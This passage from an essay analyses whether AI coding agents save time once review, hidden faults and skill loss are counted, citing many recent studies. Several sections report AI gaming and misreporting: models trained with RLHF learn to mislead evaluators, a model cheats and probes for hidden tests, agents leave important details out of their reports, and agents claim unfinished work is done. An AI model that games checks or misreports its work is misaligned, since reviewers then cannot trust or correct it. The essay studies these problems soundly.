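The estimates of labour are more useful for calculating net time. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton estimate a 22.7% fall in coding labour and a 43.4% rise in review labour. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, so if the estimates are comparable, review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%, while each one took over 50% longer to get approved. Most of the extra review labour therefore came from the increase in pull requests, and most of the delay was not extra work on each one.

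Whether companies saved labour overall depends on how much reviewing they did before. Review time grew by a larger percentage than coding time shrank, so the two changes cancel out if reviewing originally took about 52% as long as coding. An engineer who used to spend 24 hours a week coding and 6 reviewing would code for about 5.4 fewer hours and review for 2.6 more, saving 2.8 hours overall. One who used to spend 18 hours coding and 12 reviewing would lose about an hour. On these estimates, a typical programmer saves time, but a senior engineer who already spent much of the week reviewing other people's code may not.

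That calculation assumes output stays constant. If her company also finishes 13.7% more tasks, the first engineer's work per task falls by about a fifth, but that increase is the least certain number in the table. The saved time could also have gone into work that isn't counted as a finished task. Commenting on an earlier version that found no significant increase in features shipped, Jellyfish suggested that engineers may use the saved time for more testing, more thorough reviews, or tidying up old code.

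Reviews may have slowed because agents were sending reviewers worse drafts, because companies had become stricter, or both. In the August data, reviewers asked for changes on about 25% of pull requests after adoption, up from 13%, though the average pull request was no larger. The junior engineer with the weekly reviewer described a new rule, introduced after AI-generated changes had caused outages, that a senior colleague had to approve AI-generated code. A team that starts requiring senior approval will see longer waits and more requests for changes even if its agents write code as well as its people do.

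Bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the November data. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers were catching the extra faults and sending them back. Only days earlier he had written that teams flooded with AI code mostly rubber-stamp it, but he withdrew that claim after reading the paper. He still cautions that companies paying for an analytics platform are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is very different from a count of outages. Both reservations seem right, the first because one would expect review to hold up at a disciplined company.

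### Reading harder or reading less

The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. Reviewers across the hundreds of companies in Chen and Stratton's study wrote more comments and took longer. At He's company, people commented on a shrinking share of changes, but the changes they read properly also took longer to get through, and AI-written ones drew more comments. The companies differed mainly in how many changes went through without a proper human reading. By April 2026, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests at He's company. According to Pipeline Mag, they appeared on 10.8% of pull requests across the companies in Chen and Stratton's August data, although nearly 80% of those companies had used such tools. An average over hundreds of companies can also hide a fair number that behave like He's.

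The two responses affect the team's saving in opposite ways. In the earlier example, the author saves 57 minutes on a task, but the team saves 42 because her colleague spends 15 minutes longer on the review. If the colleague instead approved the change in 5 minutes without comment, down from the 30 a review used to take, the team would save 82 minutes.

Missed faults could easily reverse that order. If each missed fault takes up 20 hours, the light review loses its 40-minute advantage when it lets through a fault 3.3 percentage points more often than the careful review. If it lets one through 6.8 points more often than the review of handwritten code, the team saves no time. Neither study measured these differences, so a company that reviews less can show a larger saving on its timesheets without knowing whether the saving is real.

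The light approach makes most sense where faults have minor consequences. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and that they set targets for how much people review and how deeply, because a company that counts only merged pull requests will see the speed-up but not the change in who looks at the code.

### The people who already know the code

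In Chen and Stratton's November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. They started with much of the context that Bainbridge's operator lacks when he suddenly has to step in. The study's review times therefore come mostly from fairly well-prepared reviewers, and a company that spread the work among people new to the code should expect slower or worse reviews.

It also means that companies can't quickly clear a backlog by hiring. A new engineer can start prompting an agent on the first day but may need months to learn what an old payment system must never do. The pool of reviewers at He's company grew by half, but the published figures don't show whether the additional reviewers knew the code they were approving. He and colleagues also cite research by Xu and colleagues, who found that the added output concentrates maintenance on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers.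 According to the title of that work, AI-assisted programming decreases experienced developers' productivity.

An expert can lose time in this way even when AI speeds up her own tasks and her team's. Suppose she completes five tasks a week and saves 57 minutes on each, or 285 minutes in total. She also reviews 20 changes by colleagues, and each takes her 15 minutes longer than if they had written it by hand. The reviews add 300 minutes to her week, so she loses 15 minutes overall. Her colleagues, who also save 57 minutes per task, save 19 hours on those 20 changes, so she can be right that AI has slowed her down while her manager is right that it has made the team faster.

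A team could let its expert reviewer review less by making authors do more of the checking, or by having several people learn each part of the code. Both options take time now. If she remains the only person who can approve changes, the team avoids that extra work, but every author has to wait once she falls behind.

### Why writing code faster stops helping

A third study found the largest gains in coding activity, but those gains also shrank the most before the code reached users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's records of which AI tools each developer used. Mert Demirer also worked on the theory of chained tasks described earlier, but this study measures actual output.

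The economists had difficulty finding developers to compare with the AI users, because many who appear not to use AI use it privately. They therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Other things can change in a year, so they also tested the method on coding tools unrelated to AI.

Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by about 40%. The total increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. Lines of code rose to about 17 times the earlier level, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions that users can install) by 30%. Pipeline Mag reports newer figures from over 500,000 developers, with increases of 240% for commits, 80% for projects and still only 30% for releases.

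Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. For example, people have to review code before it joins a project and prepare a release before users get it. The model's key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. It ranges from zero for bicycle frames and wheels, since extra frames are useless without wheels, to very high for two brands of petrol. The economists estimate it at 0.25 for AI's output and human effort, which is much closer to the value for frames and wheels.

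To see what 0.25 implies, take a single stage and give code and human effort equal weight. That choice of weights is only for illustration. If both start at 1, the formula is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25.

| Code | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
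| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Going from twice the code to ten times adds only another 5 percentage points, and more code beyond that adds almost nothing. Doubling the human effort at that point doubles output, whether the team adds people or makes each person twice as effective. Giving code a larger weight raises the limit on output but doesn't remove it. A team that has already given its authors fast agents would therefore gain very little from faster ones, unless the new agents also write code that needs less review or do some of the later work.

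The elasticity doesn't show that review in particular holds releases back. The economists inferred the elasticity from how much the gains shrink between stages, and human effort covers everything people still do, including deciding what to build and when to release it. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI isn't good at them. Counting releases may also understate the gain, since a team that releases monthly can put twice as much into each version without releasing more often.

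App store data suggest that this isn't the main reason. More new apps are appearing in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of them. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good, or users haven't found them yet. These figures exclude software that companies build for their own use.

Developers can also save a lot of time even when there is a low limit on output. The study measures what they produce, not how long they work. If a developer's agent does in an hour what used to take her a day, and her colleagues still release one version a month, she has saved most of a day even though output hasn't changed. If she uses that time to generate more code that waits in a queue, she has saved no time and has made more work for the reviewer.

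Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Five-year simulations of a technology that changes every few months deserve little trust as forecasts, but the gap between these results gives managers a strong reason to push for faster approvals. Woodruff worries about how they will get them. Smaller changes and better tests would shorten the time to approval, but so would telling reviewers to approve code without reading it, and a manager who looks only at approval times couldn't tell the difference.

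## Whether experts catch errors that are not random

Even a reviewer who reads every line of a change will miss some faults. In AI-written code, faults cluster in certain kinds of task, many of them look correct, and the next person to check the code may tend to miss the same ones. If faults were random, the reviewer could reread the change or ask a colleague to read it, and each further reading would catch most of the remaining faults.

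### Clustered, plausible and shared errors

Clustered errors occur mostly in certain tasks. Suppose a shop's database holds prices in pence for orders before 2019 and in pounds for later ones, and nobody has written this down. An agent that has to add up a customer's spending might write:

```
total = sum(order.price for order in orders)
```

This is right for new customers and up to a hundred times too high for old ones. The agent will make the same mistake everywhere it handles old orders and nowhere else, so a developer who remembers the switch to pounds knows which changes to worry about. Knowing where her colleagues tend to make mistakes may help her less. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites Tambon and colleagues, who found ten bug patterns in AI-written code that differ from the bugs people write.

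Plausible errors look right. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026), which includes a study of faults in code from two AI models, gives the example of a program that silently returns a fallback value when it should report an error. An invented version might look like this:

```
def exchange_rate(currency):
    try:
        return fetch_rate(currency)
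    except ConnectionError:
        return 1.0
```

If the program can't reach the exchange-rate service, it uses a rate of 1, so a customer pays 5,000 dollars for a 5,000-yen book. A reviewer could easily mistake the last two lines for sensible handling of a lost connection.

Shared errors are those that the checker or the test is also prone to miss. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, discuss a function that has to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The important part might be:

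```
any(abs(a - b) < limit for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

The condition at the end stops the program from comparing a number with itself. But it also skips separate entries that are equal, so the program finds no close pair in the list 5, 5. In their example, an AI makes this mistake in an assertion, a line that checks the result of other code. If the AI had made the same mistake in the function, the function's wrong result would have passed the assertion. People can miss similar mistakes. When Kaufman and Murali showed programmers a wrong assertion about this function, fewer than one in five recognised that it was wrong.

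A single fault can be of all three kinds, but each kind changes the value of checking in its own way.

### What a check is worth

In an invented example, 100 changes contain 10 faults in total. An expert needs 30 minutes to check each change and catches 70% of the faults in the changes she checks. Eight of the faults lie in 20 changes that she can recognise in advance as risky.

| What she checks | Time | Faults found | Time per fault found |
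|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 changes | 50 hours | 7 | 7.1 hours |
| The 20 risky ones | 10 hours | 5.6 | 1.8 hours |
| The other 80 | 40 hours | 1.4 | 29 hours |

If a missed fault takes up 20 hours of somebody's time, as in the earlier example, checking the other 80 changes takes 40 hours and saves 28, so she would do better to let them through unchecked. At these rates, a check saves more time than it takes only when a change has more than about a 3.6% chance of containing a fault. The chance is 40% for the risky changes and 2.5% for the rest.

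When faults cluster, an expert has an advantage if she knows where the clusters are. A newcomer who picks 20 changes at random will find 1.4 faults on average in the same 10 hours. The expert could find fewer if she learned what is risky from an older model that failed in different places.

Shared errors reduce the value of a second check. If two checks each miss 30% of faults independently, together they miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same faults, they still miss 30%. A colleague who spends another 50 hours on the 100 changes finds 2.1 more faults if the errors are independent and none if they are identical. Real pairs of checks presumably fall somewhere between. If the second check misses four-fifths of what the first one missed, the two together miss 24%, so doubling the work catches only another 6% of the faults. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026)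 points out that an AI author and an AI reviewer may also share failure modes if they rely on related models.

Plausible errors lower the 70% catch rate. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the faults, she finds 4 instead of 7 in the 50 hours she spends checking a hundred changes. She can't tell why from her own results, and may well conclude that the agent has improved.

### Why the faults look right

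Programmers make errors for many reasons, such as losing concentration, misapplying a rule, or clinging to their first idea. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that a reviewer, especially an experienced one, can often catch these errors because she thinks differently from the author. A language model writes code by repeatedly producing a likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so even its faulty code resembles correct code.

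Spinellis also thinks that AI removes a safeguard. A programmer who has to change unfamiliar code by hand won't get far without understanding it, but one who approves an agent's change after the tests pass may believe she understands the code when she doesn't.

The argument about likely tokens explains why AI makes few silly mistakes better than it explains why AI would make subtle ones more often. Likely code is usually correct, and people also leave plausible faults in their code, because those are the ones they miss when they reread it. If AI removes the careless faults and leaves the rest, the average fault becomes harder to catch, but a team may have no more hard-to-catch faults than before.

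Training can make a model's errors harder to catch, because developers train models partly by rewarding output that people approve of or that passes tests. For example, a model might write 60 correct programs in every 100, and the tests might pass all 60 along with 10 of the 40 wrong ones. If training then leads the model to write only the kinds of programs that passed, in the same proportions, about 14 in 100 will be wrong, down from 40. But the tests, which used to catch three-quarters of the wrong programs, will no longer catch any.

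A team that always threw away failing programs is no worse off after the training, because 14% of the programs it lets through are wrong, as before, and it no longer spends time on retries. The danger is that the model learns new ways to pass the tests with wrong programs, which is most likely when the tests are easy to pass and correct programs are hard to write. The same applies if a person's approval replaces the tests.

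Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, produced this effect in a small model that is now long out of date. They first found that people judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. They then rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a simple stand-in for human approval. Ten students with Python experience judged programs that the model had written before and after this training. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

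The training barely changed how often the programs were right, but the students approved them more often. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on each later program (558 seconds, compared with 540), so less checking time does not explain the extra mistakes. If the expert with 10 faults in 100 changes got worse by a similar amount, they would miss nearly five faults instead of three, while doing slightly more work.

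The later programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the students stopped trying to follow them and relied on tests, which the programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, it wrote more correct programs and misled people far less. Better tests during training help, though the model can still learn to exploit gaps in them.

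Newer and much stronger models also cheat to raise their scores. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating included attempts to uncover hidden tests.

Agents' reports on their own work can also mislead by omitting or barely mentioning important details. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look good by chance. One write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and the other left them out. Owen and Bye write that the reports were not directly untrue, but the researchers still had to check each result themselves.

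Programmers encounter cruder versions of this problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 41% said they often had an agent report that it had finished when parts of the work were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got output that was plausible but incorrect. Even so, 83% said agents reduced their workload.

### What maintainers see that tests don't

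Maintainers, the people responsible for an open-source project, are about as expert as reviewers get. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written fixes. The fixes came from a benchmark of real problems in open-source code, which uses automated tests to decide whether each problem is solved. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each fix.

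The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were. The adjustment was large because they accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written fixes that METR had mixed in, all of which the projects had already merged.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests half the time on fixes that would take a person about 50 minutes, but maintainers accepted its fixes half the time only when the work would take a person about 8 minutes. Anyone who uses a benchmark score in the net-time formula will therefore underestimate how many repairs are needed.

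Some rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were just wordy or ignored the project's conventions. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier studies that found lower rates of outright error. In one, 7.8% of test-passing fixes were wrong on average, and in another, 12.75% of all an agent's fixes were wrong but passed the tests. Maintainers evidently catch many problems that tests miss, but METR had no list of known faults to compare with their decisions, so nobody knows how many faults the maintainers missed.

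The maintainers also recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the fix themselves. Comparing the two would give direct evidence on whether checking uses up the time saved, but METR's published results don't include that comparison. The models are also more than a year old and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments.

### What experience adds

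Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less independent checking than it needs. A reviewer might approve a routine that duplicates an existing one, or miss that the agent left out a test. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Their review predates AI-written code, so it doesn't show whether experienced programmers do any better when checking it.

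Kaufman and Murali gave 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, up to ten AI-written assertions each. About half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct ones but only 49% of the wrong ones. They accepted correct assertions more often than wrong ones, so they were not simply guessing, but they leaned towards approval. One wrong assertion failed only when an entry appeared twice in a list, and just 10% of those who saw it caught it. Neither years of experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do well.

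Kaufman and Murali also found that programmers who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. A check is sometimes quick because the reviewer missed the error. But people who suspected a fault often worked through an example to confirm it, which probably took up some of the extra 26 seconds. The others might therefore have missed the error even with that much more time.

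With an accurate plain-language comment beside the assertion, the programmers took about 115 seconds instead of 94 and were no more accurate. Comments that left something out made them more confident than having no comment. These results suggest that having the agent explain its code may not save reviewers time. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* is more hopeful and judges that a reader could recognise over 80% of the faults studied from a description of what the code did. But a reviewer who doesn't know there is a fault may miss it when reading the same description.

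Skill seemed to matter in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 36 programmers each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a hidden fault that passed the checks provided. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults. Those who rated themselves beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

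In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the checks provided, but often that checking could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants produced evidence that showed the fault in 35 cases, and in five of those they looked at the evidence and still missed the fault.

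Those who noticed the fault spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the fault, so this doesn't show that effective checking takes twice as long.

People also misjudge how well they have checked. In 79% of the cases where participants failed to fix the hidden fault, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Developers can apparently trust a particular change even when they distrust agents in general. In the *Hedwig* (2026) survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, more than named anything else.

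The two experiments had conflicting results on general programming skill, but both used short, self-contained functions that were new to everyone. Knowing the details of a codebase, such as the pence and the pounds, could not have helped. We can therefore learn little from them about clustered errors, where an expert in a codebase should have her biggest advantage. For plausible errors in unfamiliar code, the results suggest that experience helps modestly if at all.

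Professionals don't necessarily review code less carefully when they think an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as AI-generated, though people had written all of it. The reviewers spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer where it was more complex, but did not scan it any more closely. The researchers had planted faults but did not score whether anyone found them, so the extra time may have been wasted. In everyday practice, however, scrutiny seems to be falling. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026 human comments per line on AI-assisted changes had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate, though those on other changes had also fallen, to 46%.

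None of these experiments measured both how many known faults experts catch in AI-written changes to their own codebase and how long the review takes. The 70% and the 30 minutes in the example above are therefore still guesses for these experts.

### When faults become rare

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention probably doesn't apply to a reviewer, who is more likely to tire from having too much to take in. But after a long run of good changes, she could still stop expecting faults and relax, as Bainbridge said operators do.

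Dissanayake and colleagues found some support for this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Participants also fixed more hidden faults after seeing how their first three solutions turned out (51% compared with 28%), although practice may explain part of the increase.

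If a single success can make people less attentive, the experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Four of the six tasks contained a fault, as did about half of Kaufman and Murali's assertions, and people whose agent failed that often would check its work without being reminded. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to put much effort into, and reviewers are less likely to feel that way about a real payment system.

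As models improve, checking everything also becomes harder to justify. If faults fall from 10 in 100 changes to 1, a full check still takes 50 hours, and at the same catch rate it finds 0.7 faults on average. That saves 14 hours if a missed fault takes 20 hours to deal with later. The check breaks even only if a missed fault takes about 71 hours.

A reviewer who stops checking would then let through one fault per hundred changes, compared with three for a careful reviewer of the worse model's code. So fading attention matters less than Bainbridge's account might suggest, as long as the remaining faults are no more harmful than the worse model's. Even one missed fault may be unacceptable in a reactor or in code that moves money between banks.

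Faults are not yet rare in every kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including those two, met the standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own tasks. A team that hears of few faults also cannot safely infer that they are rare. At the company He and colleagues studied, authors did not open disproportionately many bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change, which could mean that the code was good or that its faults had not yet been found.

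### Failures that hide

Bainbridge noted that a complete breakdown is fairly easy to identify, but that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. For example, if a tank begins to leak, the controller lets in more water and the level stays normal. The operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the level starts to drop, when it may be too late. She recommended that the automatic system also monitor the process for unusual movements. She also argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously" rather than imitate people's ability to get worse gradually.

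The exchange-rate function hides a failure in much the same way, by turning a lost connection into an ordinary-looking price. A version that fails obviously is shorter:

```
def exchange_rate(currency):
    return fetch_rate(currency)
```

Now a lost connection stops the order with an error, so somebody notices the failure. The shop may lose a sale, so it might prefer to use the last known rate and warn the programmer on call. Either version is easier to check than the original, because the reviewer doesn't have to work out what happens to the customer when the fallback value is wrong.

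Obvious failures also need much less vigilance. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, when one of the agent's faults made the supplied checks fail with a comment that explained the problem, participants readily identified it. The comment gave them most of what they needed to identify the fault, but a well-written error message does the same.

But a program can only report failures it can detect. The line that adds pence to pounds returns a wrong number without producing an error. A developer could add a rule that rejects any total above some limit, but she would think of it only if she already knew about the old prices.

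## Whether experts keep the skill and knowledge that checking needs

A developer who remembers that her shop once stored prices in pence probably learned it by working on the pricing code. If agents now write that code, she may never learn the next such fact and may slowly forget this one. Bainbridge discussed lost skill and lost context together because an operator who has to take over needs everything at once. A code reviewer needs three separate things, and she can lose them at very different speeds.

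| What checking needs | How a developer loses it | Likely speed | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| General programming skill, such as tracing why a program fails | She stops practising | Years | Every check takes longer or misses more |
| Knowledge of one codebase, such as the old prices in pence | She forgets it, or other people's changes make it out of date | Months | She can't tell which changes are risky, so she checks more of them or looks things up |
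| A fresh picture of one change, including what the writer tried and rejected | She never forms it, because the agent did the writing | Immediate (a writer's own picture fades in days or weeks) | She has to build it for each change |

The speeds at which experts lose skill and knowledge are guesses. Bainbridge gave no rates even for plant operators, and the studies of programmers have been too short to measure them.

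Researchers' measurements of checking time already include any delay from lacking a fresh picture of the code, because the people they timed had not written the AI's code. The other two losses would lengthen checking later, so researchers studying this year's developers could easily miss them.

### Understanding code that an AI has just written

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 people do two programming tasks each, one with any AI tools they liked and one without. Most were students, but 14 were professional developers. They had up to 75 minutes to write a small program or extend an existing one, such as a game of Snake. An AI model then wrote questions about the code each person had produced, and they had 20 minutes to answer without AI, though they could look at the code.

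The median score for completing the task was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it, but the median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After adjusting for experience, task and other differences, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points. The loss was much larger for writing a set of tests from scratch, the task where AI helped most. Only a dozen or so master's students did that task, and they averaged 55% correct with AI and 93% without.

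People took a median of 14 minutes to answer the questions after using AI, compared with 11 minutes after working without it. This would be direct evidence that lacking a mental picture of the code slows people down, but the difference may not be real, because it was not clear when the researchers compared only the first sessions. Even if it is real, three minutes is little on a task where people got more than twice as much done with AI. The delay would probably be longer in a real review, since many of the questions were only about where the code did something, and a reviewer has to decide whether the code does it correctly.

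In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found that students who used a coding agent understood their own code much less well. The 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the rest used a chatbot that offered only general snippets of five lines or fewer. The agent's users worked faster and more accurately, but they did much worse when asked about their code from memory. Everyone then had 20 minutes to extend their program without the agent. The agent's users did slightly better, but only because they started with better programs. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

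Students who already knew web programming understood their code better, whichever tool they used. But among those who used the agent, prior knowledge made no difference to the quality of the first version, so a manager who saw only the finished pages could not have told which of these students were able to check such a page.

Neither experiment involved people working on a codebase they had known for years. An expert who already knows the code around a change should have less to work out than these participants did.

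### Keeping up with a codebase

Experts have to keep that surrounding knowledge up to date. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. One said that debugging by hand involves reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, but that all the while "you're building a model of how the system works", which people miss out on when Claude goes straight to the cause of a bug.

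In the net-time formula, that irrelevant reading is part of W, the time the task takes by hand, so skipping it counts entirely as time saved. If the reading would have made later checks quicker, skipping it makes those checks take longer, which offsets some of the saving. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for the growing gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain it.

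Agents also widen this gap by changing the code faster. Suppose a developer properly reads 40 of the 100 changes her team makes each month. If the team's output grows to 310 changes, the same proportional increase as at the company He and colleagues studied, and she still reads 40, her share falls from 40% to 13%. Some people have mostly stopped reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

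The fall in reviewers' comments per line, mentioned earlier, comes from the same paper, in which Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. But regular contributors were also submitting more code, with a median increase of 183%. If comments per line fall to 40% of their earlier level while the number of lines nearly triples, the total number of comments hardly changes. Reviewers may therefore be giving about as much attention in total as before, but spreading it over far more code. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of changes.

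Comments are weak evidence of understanding, since a reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to say about it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose testing understanding directly at the companies that develop the most advanced AI. In a comprehension audit, an independent expert picks a piece of work and calls a meeting at short notice with the people responsible for it. They must explain, without an AI's help, how they designed the work, how the important parts of the code behave, why they made their decisions, and what their results show. For every important aspect, at least one of them must know the answer and have known it when the team accepted the work. A team that fails must stop development and hold back any release that depends on the work until it has fixed the problem.

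The auditors would examine only a sample. If a team understands only 75% of its work, the chance that 17 random audits all miss the part it doesn't understand is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. If it understands 95%, the auditors need 90 audits to bring that chance below 1%.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest limiting each meeting to about ninety minutes. With three people at each meeting, 17 audits would take about 77 person-hours, which is very little for a company with hundreds of engineers, although the auditors would need much longer to prepare. The audits would take up more of the engineers' time before the meeting than during it. An engineer who gave an agent's change a five-minute glance probably can't explain it, so she would have to check changes more slowly or risk failing. The audits are meant to have this effect, but it would use up some of the time saved by light checking. Nobody has tried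 the audits yet, and a team could pass one and still have missed a fault in code it understands well.

### Learning less with AI

The best experiment on programming skill tested how well people learn, not how fast they forget. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

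The AI users averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. They also finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because both groups had read code, but the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

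How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Four people had it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the code. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. People without AI took about 25 minutes, according to Anthropic's summary. These groups are far too small to establish anything, but the two people who made sure they understood the code saved only about a minute.

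The same summary describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years. People who used AI scored lower on average at every level of experience. Long experience therefore probably doesn't protect programmers from learning less about something new when they use AI. The experiment did not test whether AI made anyone worse at what they already knew.

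*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those who had also qualified for elite international contests. The elite users may have used AI to add to their practice, or people who let it replace their practice may rarely have qualified. Neither explanation gives much reason to think that expertise protects a professional who has stopped practising.

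### Loss among established experts

The evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this. In that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

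That is a fall of about a fifth in a few months, much faster than one would expect experts to lose a skill. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign examinations at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Other results are more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's finding "a reassuring signal". Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors trained with AI did better later, although they assessed only six doctors.

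The Polish result may carry over poorly to code. A doctor has to recognise a growth on moving video, whereas a reviewer can stop, reread the code and run it. The doctors were also working without the AI they had got used to, while a reviewer can usually keep using it. But the doctors still did every examination themselves. A developer may stop writing code altogether, so she could lose more skill than they did.

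Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an expert's catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 70% to 55%. In the earlier example of 100 changes containing 10 faults, she would miss 4.5 faults instead of 3. At 20 hours each, the extra 1.5 faults would take up 30 hours, or 18 minutes per change. That is nearly a third of the author's 57-minute saving. The expert probably wouldn't notice the loss, because her checks would take no longer than before.

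Some of Anthropic's engineers worry about losing the skills they need to check AI-written code. The company describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented junior engineer might make and only someone with experience would recognise as a problem. Others said their skills were fading. But these engineers were volunteers whose answers were not anonymous, and nobody tested whether their skills had declined.

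It is therefore reasonably well established that people new to a subject can learn less about it when an AI does the work. The claim that experts lose programming skill by delegating is still an assumption. It is plausible, and experts themselves find it so, but the measured evidence of experts losing skill comes from one study of colonoscopies.

### Skills learned before AI

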